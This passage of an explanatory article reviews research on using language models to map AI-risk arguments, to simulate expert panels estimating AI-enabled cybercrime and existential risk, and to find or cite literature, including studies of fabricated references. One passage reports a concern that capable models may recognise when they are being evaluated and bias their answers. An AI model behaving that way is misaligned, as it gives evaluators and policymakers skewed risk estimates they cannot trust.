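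Nested conditions are also hard to extract. An author might write that deployment would be safe if researchers solve alignment, provided they can also verify the result, and that solving alignment would take a theoretical breakthrough. The breakthrough is a cause of alignment, while verification affects whether alignment leads to safety. A language model that puts the breakthrough, alignment and verification in a single causal chain gets the argument wrong, even though every claim in its diagram comes from the text.

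A Bayesian network can't represent a feedback loop directly, because its arrows can't lead back to where they started. For example, competition may make companies release AI systems sooner, and each early release may increase the competition. Meyer prompts the model to capture such loops without writing a cycle. One way is to give each year its own events, so that competition in 2027 leads to an early release in 2027, which leads to more competition in 2028. This works, but every added year brings more events and more probabilities to estimate. Deleting one of the arrows is simpler, but the diagram then leaves out the feedback that worried the author.

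Some arrows are not really causal. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper, AI that helps a government monitor its citizens could be a cause of a stable repressive regime or part of what makes a regime count as one. Similarly, Carlsmith's last premise is that disempowerment would itself be an existential catastrophe, not that it would cause one later, so the 0.95 probability he gives it is largely a judgement about values.

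### The "causal parrots" objection

A more general criticism is that language models don't understand causes. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues argue that a model can answer causal questions correctly because its training text contains statements about what causes what. On this view, a model's answer that altitude affects temperature repeats a fact that people established by other means, and the model may fail when nobody has written down the answer.

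One reply is that this task requires repeating other people's causal claims. A model mapping Carlsmith's report has to identify what Carlsmith thinks causes what, and it has the report to work from. The objection is much stronger where the text doesn't include a link or a probability and the model has to supply it.

There is also evidence that models are good at recalling causal relationships. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-4 which variable in a pair affected the other. It chose correctly in 97% of cases, better than earlier methods that worked from the data. But GPT-4 could reproduce parts of the test set from memory, so the score doesn't show that it could work out an unfamiliar relationship.

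Drawing a whole network is harder than judging one pair. A network of 23 events has 253 possible pairs, so even a 3% error rate would produce about eight mistakes. Asking about pairs also fails to separate direct causes from indirect ones. If pressure leads to shortened testing and shortened testing leads to deployment, a model may correctly label pressure as a cause of deployment, and the user may then draw a direct arrow that shouldn't be there.

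In *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models* (2025), Babakov and colleagues asked models for complete networks instead. They had several simulated experts each propose a structure and kept the arrows that won a majority vote. The results were significantly worse for larger networks. They also found signs that the models had memorised some well-known networks.

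These studies used older models, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But the researchers could count mistakes only because they had reference answers. Nobody has a reference diagram of how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, so good scores on familiar subjects are only indirect evidence that a model's own diagram of that risk is correct.

### A faithful map and a true map

A map can represent an argument faithfully even if the argument is wrong. If an author argues that more safety testing causes more accidents, a faithful map has an arrow from testing to accidents. Someone can check that the map is faithful by comparing it with the text or showing it to the author, but they would have to study testing and accidents to find out whether the claim is true.

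An accurate map of a report can also differ from its author's current view if the author has changed their mind. A perfect map of Carlsmith's 2021 report would still give about 5% today, although Carlsmith had raised his estimate above 10% a year after writing it.

AMTAIR's output mixes the two kinds of map. The first prompt instructs the model to reveal the author's causal beliefs without evaluating or improving them. The second casts the model as an expert in probabilistic reasoning and instructs it to estimate the probabilities, without specifying whose beliefs they should represent, so the result combines Carlsmith's views with the model's. A simple improvement would be to label each number as stated by the author, inferred by the model from the author's words, or supplied by the model itself.

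The distinction matters most when someone uses a map to choose a policy. Meyer gives the example of a rule requiring a safety certificate before deployment. The example starts with a 0.7 probability that companies deploy a misaligned system, which Meyer attributes to Carlsmith although it isn't one of Carlsmith's six figures. Meyer assumes that certification would lower this to between 0.1 and 0.2, and concludes that the risk of catastrophe would fall from about 5% to about 1.2%. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, reducing one by about three quarters reduces the total by the same proportion, so the conclusion mostly repeats the assumption about how well certification works.

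Combining maps from many papers wouldn't solve this, because the authors may have learned from one another. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. If twenty papers from such a group contain the same arrow, that is good evidence that the group believes in the causal link, but much weaker evidence that the link is real.

A faithful map still helps people locate their disagreements. Carlsmith said he mainly hoped to make debate more productive, not to promote a particular number. Suppose two people put the total risk at 5% and 9%, and their maps differ only on whether safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. They can set aside the other five premises and look for evidence about that one.

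## Asking models for probabilities of AI risks

A causal diagram of an argument needs many more probabilities than the author usually supplies, as with Meyer's network for Carlsmith's report. When a quantity can't be measured, risk analysts in fields such as nuclear power use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts. Experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers now use language models in their place. Others ask a model directly how likely a catastrophe is.

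### The Delphi method

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the best-known form of expert elicitation, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early experiment in which experts received a series of questionnaires, with controlled feedback in between.

In a typical study, each expert first gives an estimate with reasons, working alone. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the estimates and arguments, without names. The experts revise their estimates, again separately, and the process may repeat for several rounds. The facilitator combines the final estimates, usually by taking the mean or the median.

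Anonymity matters because the person who talks most in a meeting tends to have the most influence, whether or not they know much, and because people feel pressure to agree. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested the procedure on 14 groups of students, using almanac questions whose answers the researchers knew and the students didn't. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback usually made them more accurate. This is good evidence for the procedure, although the students were estimating known facts.

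Dalkey also explained that combining estimates helps because the median of a group's estimates is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual estimates are. But he warned that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one of its members, as well as at least as much information. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reports that opinions usually converge a great deal over the rounds. People can also converge on a wrong answer, so final agreement doesn't show that the method worked.

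Researchers run Delphi studies of AI risk with human experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, 2026) reports one that asked 272 participants which risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable and who is most responsible for dealing with them. But a three-round study typically takes three or four months, and AI may have changed by the time the panel finishes. A detailed risk model can also need hundreds of estimates.

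### Replacing the experts with personas

A simulated panel follows the same steps. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, write the estimate of simulated expert j in round r as:

qⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾)

Here M is the language model, Q is the question, E is the evidence in the prompt, πⱼ is the expert's persona, and F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ is the feedback from the previous round, which is empty in the first round. A language model also acts as the facilitator, so nobody has to intervene once the question is written. Within a round, the persona is the only term in the formula that differs between panellists, so any variety in the panel has to come from the personas and from randomness in sampling.

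Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a similar procedure for estimating how much AI helps criminals. They start with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they ask how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The answers link benchmark scores to risk, so an analyst can update the risk estimate when a more capable model appears.

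For each simulated expert, the language model first analyses which abilities the benchmark task requires. It then sets the lowest and highest plausible values, checks whether its first estimate is overconfident or underconfident, and considers whether the result is realistic. One of the five personas is a "red team operator", who tests companies' defences by attacking them with permission and cares about what works in practice. Murray and colleagues run the model at a temperature of 1 to encourage variety, then take the mean of the five estimates.

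Before relying on these estimates, the group ran four tests, which Quarks and colleagues describe in a separate 2025 technical report. The simulated experts distinguished harder tasks from easier ones, gave higher risks for more capable AI, and adjusted their estimates sensibly when the attacker or the defences changed. Their estimates also closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. The first three tests mainly check whether estimates differ in the right direction, so a panel that doubled every probability could still pass them. The methodology paper warns that when two methods agree, both may be wrong.

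### Human and simulated panels on the same scenario

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of AI-assisted cybercrime. For one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they compared a human panel with a simulated one. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, and then revise them after a group discussion. Every estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. Five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same questions.

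The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

Those differences compound in the total risk, which is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes, the probability of success and the damage per success. If a panel put three of the four factors at half the human figure, its total would be an eighth as large. In the study, the human experts' figures implied a much larger increase in risk from AI than the simulated experts' did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

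The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the agreement could be genuine, or that the personas may have been too similar. The second explanation seems more likely because a single model wrote every answer.

A narrow range can change the estimate as well as the apparent uncertainty. For open-ended quantities, the study uses a distribution whose average is:

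μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose an attack most likely causes $10,000 of damage but could cause anything from zero to $100,000. The average is then about $23,000. If an estimator keeps the same best guess but lowers the maximum to $20,000, the average falls to $10,000. Something like this happened in two of the nine scenarios, where the results implied that current AI reduces the expected harm from attacks. This was partly because the simulated experts had replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. They had also argued that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, and small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large reduction in total risk.

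The simulated panel also responded less consistently to task difficulty than the human panel did. In the prompt, the imagined AI could do every task up to and including the one described, so a harder task should never have led to a lower risk estimate. The human panel's total rose steadily with difficulty, but the simulated panel's sometimes fell, possibly because the human experts saw all the tasks together and knew that their numbers should rise. Murray and colleagues also suggest that the model may have judged difficulty better than they did when ranking the tasks, but that wouldn't justify a lower estimate, since the imagined AI had all the earlier abilities as well.

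Human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure a third as large as the starting value, although AI was supposed to increase it, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability. Discussion and revision are meant to catch such errors, but an extra round didn't significantly change the quality of the simulated panel's estimates, so the researchers used only one round. They don't recommend basing decisions on the exact numbers from either panel.

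### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz used questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results for different AI agents, hid one agent's score at a time, and had a panel of five personas predict it from the other agents' scores. The table shows the correlation between the predictions and the true scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

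| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | All names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 | 0.93 | −0.40 |

With full information, these two models' predictions were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the visible scores. The panels used only one round, so the high correlations don't show whether feedback and revision help.

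When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks and left only the numbers, most of the accuracy disappeared. The negative correlations look worse than they are, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the scores that remain. Take three agents with scores of 10, 20 and 60. Someone who always guesses the average of the other two will guess 40, 35 and 15, which is a perfect negative correlation. The anonymous panels were probably doing a noisy version of this. (BountyBench's 0.30 is also an average within each type of task, and on that measure the full-information figure is 0.71.)

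Most of the improvement came from restoring the agents' names. One simulated expert reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than Claude 4.5 Sonnet but clearly stronger than o3-mini, and placed its score between theirs. Lorenz and Fritz reasonably treat the improvement as evidence that the panels use relevant information. It also means that the panels' accuracy depends heavily on the information the model already has about what it is comparing.

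Simple memorisation doesn't explain the results. When the researchers asked for the Cybench scores without showing any other results, the errors were about three to four times as large. In addition, BountyBench and CyberGym came out after the training cutoffs of both models in the table.

The panels were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Each simulated expert gave a range of plausible values, but these ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz say that readers shouldn't treat the ranges as confidence intervals. This seriously limits their use in risk analysis, where the upper end of the range often matters most.

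### When feedback spreads a mistake

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware exercise with GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, this time with two rounds. One question asked for the average ransom payment. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. The researchers wanted $550,000 to be the starting point, but the wording was ambiguous. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, the average over all victims.

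In the Opus panel, the remaining expert read the question as intended and estimated $575,000 for the lowest level of AI ability. The facilitator reported a panel mean of $254,000 and said that one estimate was notably higher. That expert then treated its estimate as an outlier and cut it to $275,000. The corresponding expert in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and correctly guessed that the others were mixing the size of payments with the chance of payment. When the researchers reworded the question, all ten experts gave initial estimates within 6% of $550,000.

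Encouragingly, the researchers could find the error by reading the models' reasoning and could rerun the panel cheaply. For Opus, they needed the reasoning traces, because its written explanations did not include the calculation. But the case also shows that feedback can make a panel more confident but less accurate.

Feedback also removed most of the variation between personas. Across the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 points after feedback. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. In another test, replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the results by only two or three points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, instead of the final spread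 within a panel.

### From test scores to risks nobody can measure

Predicting a benchmark score means placing one agent among others like it. On Cybench, the panel could see how 19 other agents had done on the same 40 tasks. The largest deviation on CyberGym occurred where the hidden agent had beaten every agent the panel could see, so the panel had to extrapolate. Questions about future catastrophes all require such extrapolation, because there is no comparable record of how societies fared after building very advanced AI.

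Comparisons with human experts can't show whether a model's estimates are accurate. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked two panels of experts how likely attackers were to succeed at one step of an attack with AI of varying ability. Lorenz and Fritz repeated this with GPT-5.1 in five minutes, for $1.69. Its estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two panels differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 must have differed from the second panel by at least 11.6 points on average, and nobody knows which panel was right.

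Estimates can also differ widely between models. In the ransomware exercise, the sheet gave a starting value of ten attackers. For the most capable AI, the human median estimate was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. The same limits on growth, such as law enforcement, appeared at similar rates in both models' explanations, so the explanations didn't help the researchers account for the difference.

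Lorenz and Fritz accept that no test can conclusively prove an estimate of something unobservable, but they argue that the estimator can still be tested. A reliable one should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should move in the right direction as relevant evidence comes in. Failing either test would disqualify it, while passing provides partial support. They add that human expert panels have the same limitation, and that a simulated panel is at least easy to inspect and rerun.

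This is a good way to reject bad estimators, but many estimators still pass. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both passed, but gave 27 and 175. It can also be hard to tell whether an estimate has moved by the right amount. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level, then added recent measurements to the prompt. The measurements were within a fraction of a millimetre of the earlier trend, yet GPT-5.1's median for the year 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that this change was the right size. Comparing models with human panels still has some value because it can reveal ambiguous questions, such as the one about ransoms.

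*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. Some participants worried about simulated experts because the approach is new and has little empirical support. There was also a strong wish to test it properly, because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. The resulting paper concludes that Quarks and colleagues produced estimates that were coherent and plausible in direction, but had not yet shown that the numbers were accurate.

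Jackson and colleagues point out that a language model estimating the danger from language models is assessing its own kind of system, a problem human panels don't have. More capable models may be better at recognising when they are being evaluated and biasing their answers. Policymakers may also trust a simulated panel less than a human one, even if it forecasts equally well. The paper recommends combining simulated experts with human oversight.

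They also explain why ordinary validation is so difficult. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but a model of an AI catastrophe is meant to help prevent the event that would test it. Testing individual steps would partly solve this, for example with trials that measure how much an AI model helps novices complete a task. Such trials would be particularly useful because much of the existing evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Mario Fritz co-wrote both *Scalable Delphi* and the cybercrime study, and three of his co-authors on the cybercrime study helped write the workshop paper.

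### One question for 241 models

Skipping the panel and asking for the final probability is much simpler. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question came word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model gave a probability, a range it was 90% confident contained the true value, the most likely cause and a short explanation. The models had no web access. Kauk asked each one five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and the experiment cost about $35.

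| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The models agreed with each other far more closely than the researchers did. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because Kauk averaged each model's answers over five runs, which reduces random variation. Judging from Kauk's reliability figures, single answers would have a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

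The models also agreed about the cause. Kauk offered four options in random order: loss of control over AI ("rogue AI"), competitive pressure, failures within organisations and malicious use. Loss of control received 88% of answers, competitive pressure 10%, organisational failures 1% and malicious use 0% after rounding. The models could choose only one option, although Kauk's prompt acknowledged that the causes can interact. For instance, both leading options apply if competition leads a company to release a system that it then can't control. The question may also have favoured loss of control, because people who worry about it usually fear permanent disempowerment.

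Newer models' estimates were closer together but not higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026 and 3.4 among those released on or after that date. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. In Kauk's statistical analysis, a typical model's estimate would be 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens and 13.2% at $16. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates but widened the ranges, mostly by raising their upper ends.

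Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training text, which includes published expert polls, and the choices developers made in later training, rather than independent judgement. In total, 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and other explanations may have relied on them without saying so. Kauk warns that AI systems may therefore convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. This resembles the homogenisation of ideas in brainstorming, but here a user who sees the same number from five models may take the repetition as confirmation.

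Human estimates also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median in the 2023 survey, which set no deadline, was 5%. A model trained on the writing of both groups, and of many people who think the risk is negligible, could output 10% without weighing any of their arguments.

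Kauk leaves open another possible explanation for the narrowing. Language models have some ability to predict their own behaviour, so newer ones might be basing their estimates partly on knowledge of what they can do. The higher estimates from expensive models would fit this explanation, but also a simpler one, that those models have absorbed more of the writing about AI risk. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers keep published estimates out of the training text. Even accurate self-knowledge would cover only part of the question, because the risk also depends on what companies and governments do.

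The study used one English prompt, so it doesn't show how stable the models' 10% estimate is. A different wording might shift all their estimates in the same direction.

### How many opinions is that?

A panel is worth less than its number of members when the members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of k estimates has an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is r. The variance of the average error is then:

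σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

An average of n independent estimates has a variance of σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table applies this to a simulated panel of five, to Kauk's models and to the researchers in the 2023 survey. All the correlations are assumptions.

| Correlation between errors | 5 simulated experts | 241 models | 1,321 researchers |
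|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 241 | 1,321 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, five simulated experts count as about 1.2 independent ones, and 241 models count as about 1.25. The effective size of a panel can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Human experts also read the same papers and talk to one another, so a survey of 1,321 researchers doesn't provide 1,321 independent opinions either. But the researchers' errors are probably less correlated than those of models that share much of their training text, and using a single model to simulate all five experts is likely to produce the highest correlation.

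Nobody knows the value of r for questions about AI catastrophe. Measuring it would take many similar questions with known answers. Close agreement on one question isn't enough, because the models would also agree if they were all right. The spread of their answers reflects only the errors they don't share. A naive calculation from Kauk's figures gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points around the mean of 10.2%. This margin describes how precisely the study measured what these models tend to answer, and the actual risk could lie far outside that range.

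By the formula, reducing the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the effective size of a five-member panel from 1.2 to 1.7, a bigger gain than adding 236 more members at the old correlation. Adding human specialists who have worked with different evidence would therefore probably improve a panel more than adding another language model.

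## Finding and citing the literature

Someone with no specialist to consult may ask a language model which papers address a question. The model can recall references from its training text or take them from documents supplied by retrieval. The resulting lists look alike, but recall often produces fabricated references (citations to works that don't exist), while a well-designed retrieval system almost never does.

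### Why recall produces fabricated references

References are easy to imitate because they follow a rigid format with predictable parts. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from marketing. When asked for recent papers on a way of grouping customers, GPT-4.1 offered a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", which does not exist. Some of the authors' surnames, the start of the title and the name of the journal come from different real publications, and GPT-4.1 made up the rest. Each piece was a likely continuation of the text before it, and nothing checked that the pieces belonged to one paper.

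Models cite famous papers more accurately because many documents repeat the same reference in nearly the same words, and training makes that exact sequence very probable. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of citations (correlation 0.75). GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,200 citations. It got titles and first authors right more easily than journals and page numbers, and it hardly learned publication years.

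The threshold is rough, since it comes from one model and about 80 papers. Still, the pattern suggests that recall is weakest for recent and specialised work, which includes much of the writing on AI risk.

### How often models make references up

The early figures are from Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on the same 42 topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit, and then searched for all 636 cited works. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Many of the real references had a wrong year, page number or other detail, so only about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors. The models wrote five of the 84 reviews as empirical studies, with invented methods and results.

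Those were broad topics, the kind first-year students write about. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) asked the newer GPT-4o specialists' questions without retrieval. They found that 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine didn't exist.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025. They asked each model for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science, then used software to search for the titles in bibliographic databases and on the web. Of the 331,809 references, 50.3% had no match. The rate was 14.2% for DeepSeek's model, 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. It also rose with the publication year the model gave, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for 2025. Xu and colleagues describe these rates as a controlled baseline, because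 people usually want a reference for a particular argument, not a list for a whole field.

GPT-5 looks much better in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used questions based on orthopaedic guidelines. The default version of ChatGPT fabricated 7.1% of 2,736 references, although fewer than half of all the references were correct in every detail. The subject, prompts and software around the model all differed from those in *GhostCite*, so it makes little sense to speak of a single fabrication rate for a model.

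Language models are unreliable at checking whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers, with online search switched on. On average, the models classified 38% correctly, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. The invalid references were probably hard cases, since authors and reviewers had failed to catch them, but the models also rejected most of the valid ones.

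Agreement between models is more useful for checking references than it was for forecasts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 references from ten models, found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same reference. Different models rarely produce the same fake title, and the real papers they have in common tend to be famous. Requiring agreement therefore probably also removes most of the little-known papers that a researcher would need help finding.

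### A retrieval system, step by step

OpenScholar, built by Asai and colleagues, searches 45 million open-access papers. It first splits the papers into 234 million passages of 250 words each, then attaches the paper's title to each passage and computes an embedding for it. A user could then ask, for example, whether competition between AI companies shortens safety testing.

| Step | What the system does | What can go wrong |
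|---|---|---|
| Query | Computes an embedding of the question, and has a language model write keywords for a separate paper search | The keywords miss another field's terms, such as "time to market" |
| Search | Takes the 100 passages with the closest embeddings, and adds papers from the keyword search and a web search | The best paper isn't in any of these collections, or only its abstract is |
| Ranking | Has a second model read the question with each passage and score its relevance, then gives extra weight to papers with many citations | A new or little-cited paper drops out |
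| Reading | Puts the top ten passages in the prompt, with at most three from any paper | An important qualification is in the next block, which the model never receives |
| Answer | Has the model write a draft with citation markers, criticise it and revise it, searching again if something is missing | The model overstates a finding or puts the marker for one paper on a claim from another |
| Citation check | Has the model look for unsupported statements and add citations to them | The model adds a paper that is on the right topic but doesn't support the statement |

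Search tools that link each citation marker to a passage they retrieved prevent most fabricated references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains how ordinary code can enforce this link. The software labels the retrieved records R1, R2 and so on, and the model cites those labels in its draft. A script then checks every label in the draft against the list and sends the draft back if one doesn't match. The script also fills in the titles and links, so the model doesn't write them.

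The script can't check whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. Suppose the answer states that competition has halved testing time and cites a survey in which managers said they expected shorter tests. The label is valid, the paper exists and the link works, but the survey didn't measure testing time.

The test results for OpenScholar show the same gap between real references and supported claims. A version built on a small open model with 8 billion weights cited no fabricated papers in computer science or biomedicine. To measure support, Asai and colleagues used citation recall, the share of statements needing a citation whose sources support them, and citation precision, the share of citations that are relevant and necessary. They combined the two as:

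F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On computer science questions, GPT-4o scored 0.1 out of 100 without retrieval and 39.5 inside OpenScholar. The small model scored 47.9, and PaperQA2, a rival system, scored 48.0. The measure is strict, because it can mark a sentence as unsupported when the citation is in the next sentence. Without the ranking step, the small model's score fell to 28.2.

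Sixteen experts compared the systems' answers with ones that other experts had spent about an hour writing. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human answers in 70% of comparisons, and GPT-4o alone in 32%, mainly because OpenScholar covered more material. OpenScholar's answers were also 2.4 times as long as the human ones, but when the researchers shortened a sample to about the human length, the experts still preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases. Their main complaint about the references was that some papers were outdated or less relevant than the standard ones.

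Declining to answer is another safeguard. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), the paper on PaperQA2, reports that the earlier system, PaperQA, correctly answered 36.7% of a set of multiple-choice questions about the literature. It was right on 76.5% of the questions it answered, so it must have declined about half. PaperQA2 improved on both figures.

Commercial tools for searching academic papers work in a similar way. Tay checked 100 references from two of them, Consensus and Undermind, and found that none were fabricated. Fourteen had small errors, mostly a wrong year or a preprint listed in place of the journal version, and seven others needed checking by hand but were real. The test was small and informal, so the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 3%.

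### Search engines and research agents

Xu and colleagues found that giving models online search did not consistently lower the rate of fabricated references. This is probably because nothing required the models to take their references from the search results, so they could still write them from memory.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses cited by eight models with search and two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't work. Between 3% and 13% also had no saved copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which suggests that the pages never existed, though the archive may have missed some real ones. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113 addresses per question and had the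 highest rate of apparent fabrication, 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's agent.

Rao and colleagues found a simple remedy for broken links. When they gave three newer models a link-testing tool, fewer than 1% of the addresses in the models' final answers were confirmed as broken, although the tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected.

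A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such errors through three leading open-source research agents. Some components of these agents summarise search results, others turn the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" uses the notes to write the report. The researchers compared sentences from each component with the material it had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the material didn't support it, if it relied on uncited material, or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

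Components that worked on one document at a time made errors in 1% to 15% of sentences. In the system called AI-Q, the component that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62% of sentences, and the one that wrote notes from those summaries made errors in 71%. The orchestrators' rates were 17%, 31% and 93%, with the highest in the system that used a small model throughout. Many of the sentences counted as errors were accurate but had lost their citations, so these are not rates of false statements. In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, and about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements. When the researchers told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of notes, citation recall rose by only 5%.

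A language model made these judgements and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so the exact percentages are uncertain. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, no current benchmark checks the claim, the citation, the source passage and the reliability of the source together.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Two large audits in 2026 tried to count the fabricated references that reach the scientific literature. One, a letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, covered nearly 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Its software skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, a number from the main index of biomedical papers (HealthDay, *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number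 of medical papers*). The audit counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar (The Decoder, *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*).

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, spread over 2,810 papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of those papers at the time, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, from the University of Eastern Finland, a co-author's university. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

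Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method on 111 million references from PubMed Central and three sites for preprints, which are papers that authors share before peer review. They looked for each title in two large databases, removed websites and other non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some references never find a match, because of typing errors or obscure sources. The researchers therefore used the rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later rise to language models. In simplified form:

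fabricated references ≈ (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before ChatGPT) × number of references

The table gives their estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
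| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

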